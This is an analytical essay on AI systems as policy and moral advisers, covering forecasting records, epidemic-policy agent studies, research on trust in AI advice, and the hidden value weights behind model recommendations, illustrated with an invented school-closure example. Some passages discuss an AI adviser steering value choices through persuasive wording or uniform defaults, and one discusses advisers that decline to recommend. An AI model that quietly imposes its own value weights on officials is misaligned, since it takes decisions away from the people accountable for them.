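Within minutes, an AI system can draft an assessment of how a school closure would affect children, so a future government could hardly say it had no time to get one. Ministers may also have good reason to believe its predictions. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

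Economists and policymakers already use chatbots to summarise documents and suggest policies, according to Chupilkin's *Left Leaning Models* (2025), though there is little evidence on how often they follow the suggestions. Suppose a chatbot has correctly predicted hospital admissions for six months. A health minister who relies on it may ask it whether to close schools, and treat the answer as another prediction.

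### What a forecasting record covers

Contest forecasters typically predict what will happen, such as how many COVID-19 patients will be in hospital on 1 February. The minister needs to know how many there will be if she closes the schools and if she doesn't. Alexander (2026) calls these conditional forecasts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and lists them among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do well. They are hard to check because only one of the two futures happens, which was also the problem with Report 9's no-action scenario. So the minister would be trusting the chatbot beyond its record even before she asked it to weigh the tradeoffs.

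Researchers have begun to build AI advisers for epidemics. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model proposes measures for each American state and a second model, trained on past outbreaks, predicts the results. In a simulation of the Omicron wave, the system's policies led to 59% fewer hospitalisations over eight weeks than the states' actual policies.

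People have to give such a system a goal. Memon and colleagues scored it mainly on hospitalisations, and they acknowledge that political and economic constraints "fall outside the present goal space". They also gave it rules, based on public-health protocols, about which measures are proportionate to an outbreak. These rules never allowed a full stay-at-home order in 2,640 decisions on real American data. Whoever writes a rule like that has decided how much liberty people should give up to prevent infections, and the language model can't override that decision. The system is a research project, and Memon and colleagues want people to make the final decisions.

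In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), a language model plays Jennifer, the mayor of an imaginary city of a million people. Her instructions say that the economy and public health both matter and that she should keep the city open when feasible. They leave the model to set how much business to give up to prevent an infection. When the researchers added a paragraph explaining how epidemics grow, Jennifer restricted businesses earlier and more heavily, and cases fell by about a third. The researchers call this an improvement in "decision quality", but they didn't measure lost business. They measured cases, transmission and forecasting errors, and a mayor could do very well on the first two by keeping every shop closed for a year.

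*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that avoid much of this tradeoff. They mostly change when people travel between states, while keeping the total number of trips over several weeks the same. In a simulation of five states in 2020, this led to 26% fewer infections and 34% fewer deaths than actually occurred. Rescheduling a trip is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling it, although being allowed to travel next month doesn't help a man whose mother is dying this week.

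An AI system's goal can affect its advice more than what it knows does. In *Economic World Model* (2026), an AI planner used a simulated economy to choose policies. When the researchers told it to maximise a measure of social welfare, it raised income taxes, and welfare rose by 34% while national output fell by 11%. When they told it to build up the pension fund, it nearly doubled contributions, and output fell by only 2.5%. The simulation can't show which of these outcomes a country should prefer.

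### Does trust spread from predictions to values?

There is good evidence that people carry trust in an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 Americans to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with an AI's help. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each answer, participants saw whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be.

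Participants who finished one task with 10 percentage points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. So someone who came to think the AI was right 80% of the time, rather than 50%, would expect it to be right about 10 points more often on an unrelated task. Participants also changed their minds only about half as much as the evidence warranted, which suggests misplaced trust could last a while.

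An AI system that is good at grammar may well be good at planning trips too, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict when they make judging it afresh on each task the rational standard. But accurate predictions of hospital admissions are much weaker evidence about how much schooling a country should give up to prevent a death. In Matthew Bennett's terms, such predictions justify epistemic trust, while following the advice to close schools requires recommendation trust.

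This experiment can't show whether trust spreads to value questions, because every task in it had a correct answer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites healthcare research suggesting that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent. But *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) warns against assuming that trust works the same way in every field, because earlier studies found that people looked for different qualities in an AI for healthcare, finance and law.

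People rate AI moral advice highly when they read it. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to judge advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The Decoder reports that the raters saw no significant difference in nuance.

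The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read an answer quickly may struggle to accept a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. Good writing may also explain some of the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral judgements to those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the way the answers were written.

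In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 72.6% of participants who had read the dilemmas but no advice said they would rather have advice from a human expert than from an AI. Among those who read both Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% found Appiah's more useful when the advice was labeled, and 46.3% did when it wasn't. The drop from 72.6% doesn't purely measure people changing their minds, because the first group chose an adviser and the others chose the more useful answer. Comparing the labeled and unlabeled groups avoids this problem, and suggests that the AI label put off about 7% of people.

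These results are some evidence that trust does not spread easily from predictions to values. Many participants presumably knew that chatbots were good at factual questions but still wanted a person's advice on a moral one. Reading the advice seems to have won some of them over. An AI adviser might therefore gain influence over value questions mainly by writing persuasively, which Chris Whitty had less opportunity to do in a press conference.

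The Ethicist also answers readers' personal problems, and someone who trusts a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel may not want it to set national policy. To test whether trust in an AI's predictions carries over to its policy advice, researchers could show half their participants an excellent forecasting record for the AI and the other half a mediocre one. They would then tell all participants the true effects of a school closure and give them the same AI recommendation. If the group shown the excellent record followed the recommendation more often, the record would have influenced them even though they no longer needed forecasts. None of these experiments included such a test.

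### The weights behind a recommendation

Maxim Chupilkin's experiment came close to isolating the value weights in AI policy advice. He asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a minister or central banker and to score a proposed policy from 0 to 100. Each proposal came with a high or low forecast for each of seven outcomes. He tested all 128 combinations 100 times for each of five kinds of policy. Because he supplied the forecasts, the model only had to judge how good the outcomes would be, not predict them.

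High unemployment lowered the score by 16 points, greater inequality and greater pollution by 14 each, and a higher risk of bank trouble by 13. High public debt lowered it by 9 points and high inflation by 7, while faster growth raised it by only 3. In a smaller test, Chupilkin found that unemployment also had the largest effect on the scores given by four other models. It moved the score given by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 42 points.

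Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left. That conclusion depends partly on the sizes of the changes he chose, since growth varied by 1.5 percentage points and a bigger difference might have mattered more. The models are also old now. But a finance minister who asked one of them about a stimulus package would have received advice that gave jobs far more weight than growth, and could not have seen this from the score alone.

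More recent models have their own priorities as well. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 medical dilemmas in which both options were reasonable. In one, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them leave. Each option had labels, which doctors had reviewed and sometimes revised, for how it affected four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained each model's choices, using the formula

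log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄.

Each d measures, on a scale from −2 to 2, how much better the first option serves one of the values, and each w is the weight on that value. If a model keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when the other would do more good, autonomy gets a large weight in the formula.

As a group, the doctors put 44% of their weight on autonomy. Four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, put only 6% to 13% on it. The other eight models were about as close to the doctors as a group as individual doctors were. These percentages are uncertain, because when eight doctors relabelled the dilemmas from scratch, the top value changed for half of the models. The relabelling made much less difference to which models were furthest from the doctors.

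Each model was also far more consistent across repeated answers than doctors were with each other. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. When the researchers put each dilemma to a model ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times for 82% of the dilemmas. The answers usually mentioned values on both sides before making a recommendation, so a patient who read one would see a balanced discussion and might not guess that the model recommends the same option almost every time.

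Other studies have found different weights with different methods:

- In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice first when allocating medical resources, and mostly took it to mean equal shares rather than more for those in greater need.
- *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money would make up for a user's wait, walk, hunger or pain. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o wanted considerably more for the same discomforts.
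- *Utility Engineering* (2025) calculated from GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The last result is alarming, but it may not predict the advice GPT-4o would give. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences researchers elicit from models and what the models do. A model's recommendations on realistic cases, like those Chandak and colleagues used, are better evidence of how it would advise people.

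Even then, a model may not have one fixed set of weights. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that each model has a default attitude to risk when its instructions leave a tradeoff open, but that its choices shift with how the researchers present the options. In Chandak's study, however, rewording a dilemma changed fewer than 9% of recommendations. Getting the same answer every time is some evidence that the weights are stable, but a user would learn more by rewording the question.

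### Four thousand pupil-weeks per death

Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that closing a city's schools for eight weeks would prevent 100 deaths. The city has 50,000 pupils, so they would lose

50,000 × 8 = 400,000 pupil-weeks of school,

or 4,000 pupil-weeks for each death prevented. (This whole example is invented.)

When the mayor asks the system what she should do, it could tell her to close the schools. It could instead tell her that closing them would mean losing about 4,000 pupil-weeks of school for each death prevented, and ask whether that is more than she is willing to give up.

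Both answers draw on the same knowledge, but the first also assumes that preventing a death is worth losing at least 4,000 pupil-weeks of school. The mayor can't tell whether the system would have given the same answer if the loss were 40,000. If she would give up only 2,000 to prevent a death, she will close the schools against her own priorities and think she is following the evidence. With the second answer, she has to decide for herself whether the loss is worth it, and parents can ask her why she thought 4,000 was acceptable.

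The second answer isn't perfectly neutral either. Four thousand pupil-weeks is equivalent to about 100 children each missing a whole school year, which sounds terrible. But under the closure each child in the city would miss eight weeks, which many people would find bearable. The system has to describe the loss somehow, and its wording may influence her. It has also counted every pupil-week equally, although a six-year-old with no computer at home will probably lose more than a teenager with her own room and a tutor.

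A bigger problem is that the question covers only one length of closure. Suppose the first four weeks would prevent 80 of the deaths and the last four would prevent 20. Pupils would lose 200,000 pupil-weeks of schooling in each half, which is 2,500 per death prevented in the first half and 10,000 in the second. The table shows what the mayor should do at different weights, where a weight is the number of pupil-weeks she would give up to prevent one death. The net benefit is the number of deaths prevented multiplied by her weight, minus the pupil-weeks lost.

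| Pupil-weeks she would give up to prevent a death | Net benefit of 4 weeks (pupil-weeks) | Net benefit of 8 weeks (pupil-weeks) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −40,000 | −200,000 | Keep schools open |
| 6,000 | 280,000 | 200,000 | Close for 4 weeks |
| 12,000 | 760,000 | 800,000 | Close for 8 weeks |

A mayor who would give up as many as 6,000 pupil-weeks would readily accept an average loss of 4,000, and would then close the schools for twice as long as she should by her own standards. An AI system could prevent this by running hundreds of weights and closure lengths in seconds and showing her the weights at which the best choice changes, here 2,500 and 10,000. She would only need to know which range her own weight falls in. The advisers of 2020 could have prepared a table like this too, but an AI could do it with almost no effort.

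### How an AI adviser differs from SAGE

A broadly competent AI could supply much of the knowledge that SAGE was missing. It could estimate how a closure would affect jobs and reading as well as infections, so a finance ministry could no longer say that nobody had a model. But the AI would still lack the authority to decide how much weight each effect should get. Even if it reasoned about ethics better than any philosopher, David Estlund could still object that expertise alone doesn't give it the right to decide.

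Voters can no more remove an AI adviser than they could remove Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. They could remove Boris Johnson's government, just as they could remove a minister who did whatever a chatbot recommended. That minister might find the chatbot an even better excuse than "the science", because there would be no human adviser to tell a public inquiry years later that she had misused the advice.

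One AI adviser can reach many more people than any of the scientific advisers did during the pandemic. SAGE advised the UK's governments, while Norway, Sweden and Denmark had separate advisers, who disagreed with each other. If all of those governments had consulted the same AI, they might have made the same mistake at the same time. Danish voters could punish their prime minister for that mistake at an election, but they would have no such power over the foreign company that trained the AI.

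The same thing can happen to individuals. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which doctors split 55 to 45. If they see different doctors, about 550 will get one recommendation and 450 the other, and any of them can seek a second opinion. If they all ask the same chatbot, nearly all of them may get the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that models as a group were less varied than doctors, so the danger comes from one model becoming everybody's default. Consulting several models would help, but somebody would have to choose them and decide how to weigh their answers, as governments do with the members of a committee.

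The hidden weights an adviser gives to different values are easier to find in an AI than in a person, though. Chupilkin put 640 invented scenarios to a model 100 times each, which would be impractical with a chief medical officer. A government could run such a test before relying on a system and publish the results, but it would have to repeat the test for every new version.

Training an AI adviser on good moral advice may not remove the problem, because people disagree about moral questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early attempt called MedEthEx, in which a medical ethicist judged a series of cases and the program learned to predict her judgments on new ones. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Today's models learn from the writings of millions of people who disagree, but they still usually recommend one thing when a user asks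 what to do.

Developers could instead have the system use each user's own weights, but Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that models' default priorities are difficult to override. A developer would also have to decide whether the system should serve what people want now or what would be good for them later. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models' scores on many policy statements changed when they acted as trustees of people's long-term interests rather than as delegates of their current wishes. For a statement in favour of universal healthcare, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.65 to 1.00. A company that chooses the trustee role for its chatbot is making a political decision for everyone who uses it.

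### When a refusal to recommend fails people

An adviser who never recommends anything can do harm too. If hospitals will overflow on Friday and a mayor has an hour to decide whether to close schools, she may not want to study a table of options. If she can't decide, the schools stay open, so leaving the decision entirely to her in effect favours the status quo. A frightened patient who asks a chatbot for help at night, and can't afford a second opinion, may feel abandoned if it tells her it all depends on her values.

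Jonathan Birch's exception for grave emergencies would let a human adviser tell ministers what to do. Giving an AI the same permission is riskier. One of Birch's conditions is that a neutral list of options wouldn't reliably lead ministers to the right action. An AI that advised dozens of governments and wrongly judged this condition met could press them all towards the same policy at once.

But an adviser can often base a recommendation on the other person's priorities. If the patient has said that being at home matters more to her than living a few months longer, the chatbot can say, "Then I'd choose palliative care." She can act on that without accepting anybody else's priorities. An elected mayor can get the same kind of recommendation by telling the system how much schooling she is prepared to give up.

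Chatbots currently seem more likely to recommend an option too readily than to refuse. Chandak and colleagues first told the models to choose an option. When they dropped this instruction and let the models decline, about 99% of the answers still recommended one.

Another argument for relying on AI in value questions is that most people don't know how much weight they give to competing values. Hardly anyone could say how many pupil-weeks of school they would give up to prevent a death. A chatbot could help by asking about concrete cases and pointing out conflicts between the answers. It might tell the mayor, "You'd close the schools at 4,000 pupil-weeks per death, but last month you kept the stadium open when closing it would have prevented two deaths. Do you still agree with both?" Christian Terwiesch, a researcher on the Ethicist experiment, also suggests asking a chatbot for advice in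 the style of different thinkers, such as Mother Teresa and Barack Obama.

This could make people's decisions more their own, but there is little evidence yet that it does. *Limitations of Computational Morality* discusses proposals to use AI to overcome the psychological limits on people's moral thinking. It quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who doubts that people who use AI to act as if they were more intelligent have really improved their minds. A mayor could likewise repeat a chatbot's arguments without thinking them through. Researchers could test for this by asking people for their weights again a month later, after they have heard the best objections from someone on the other side.

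A government could use AI to repeat the 2020 Dutch consultation, in which about 30,000 people chose which restrictions to relax. A chatbot could answer each person's questions and explain the effects of each choice in terms they understood. It would also determine which effects people saw first, and it might put the same ones first in all 30,000 conversations.
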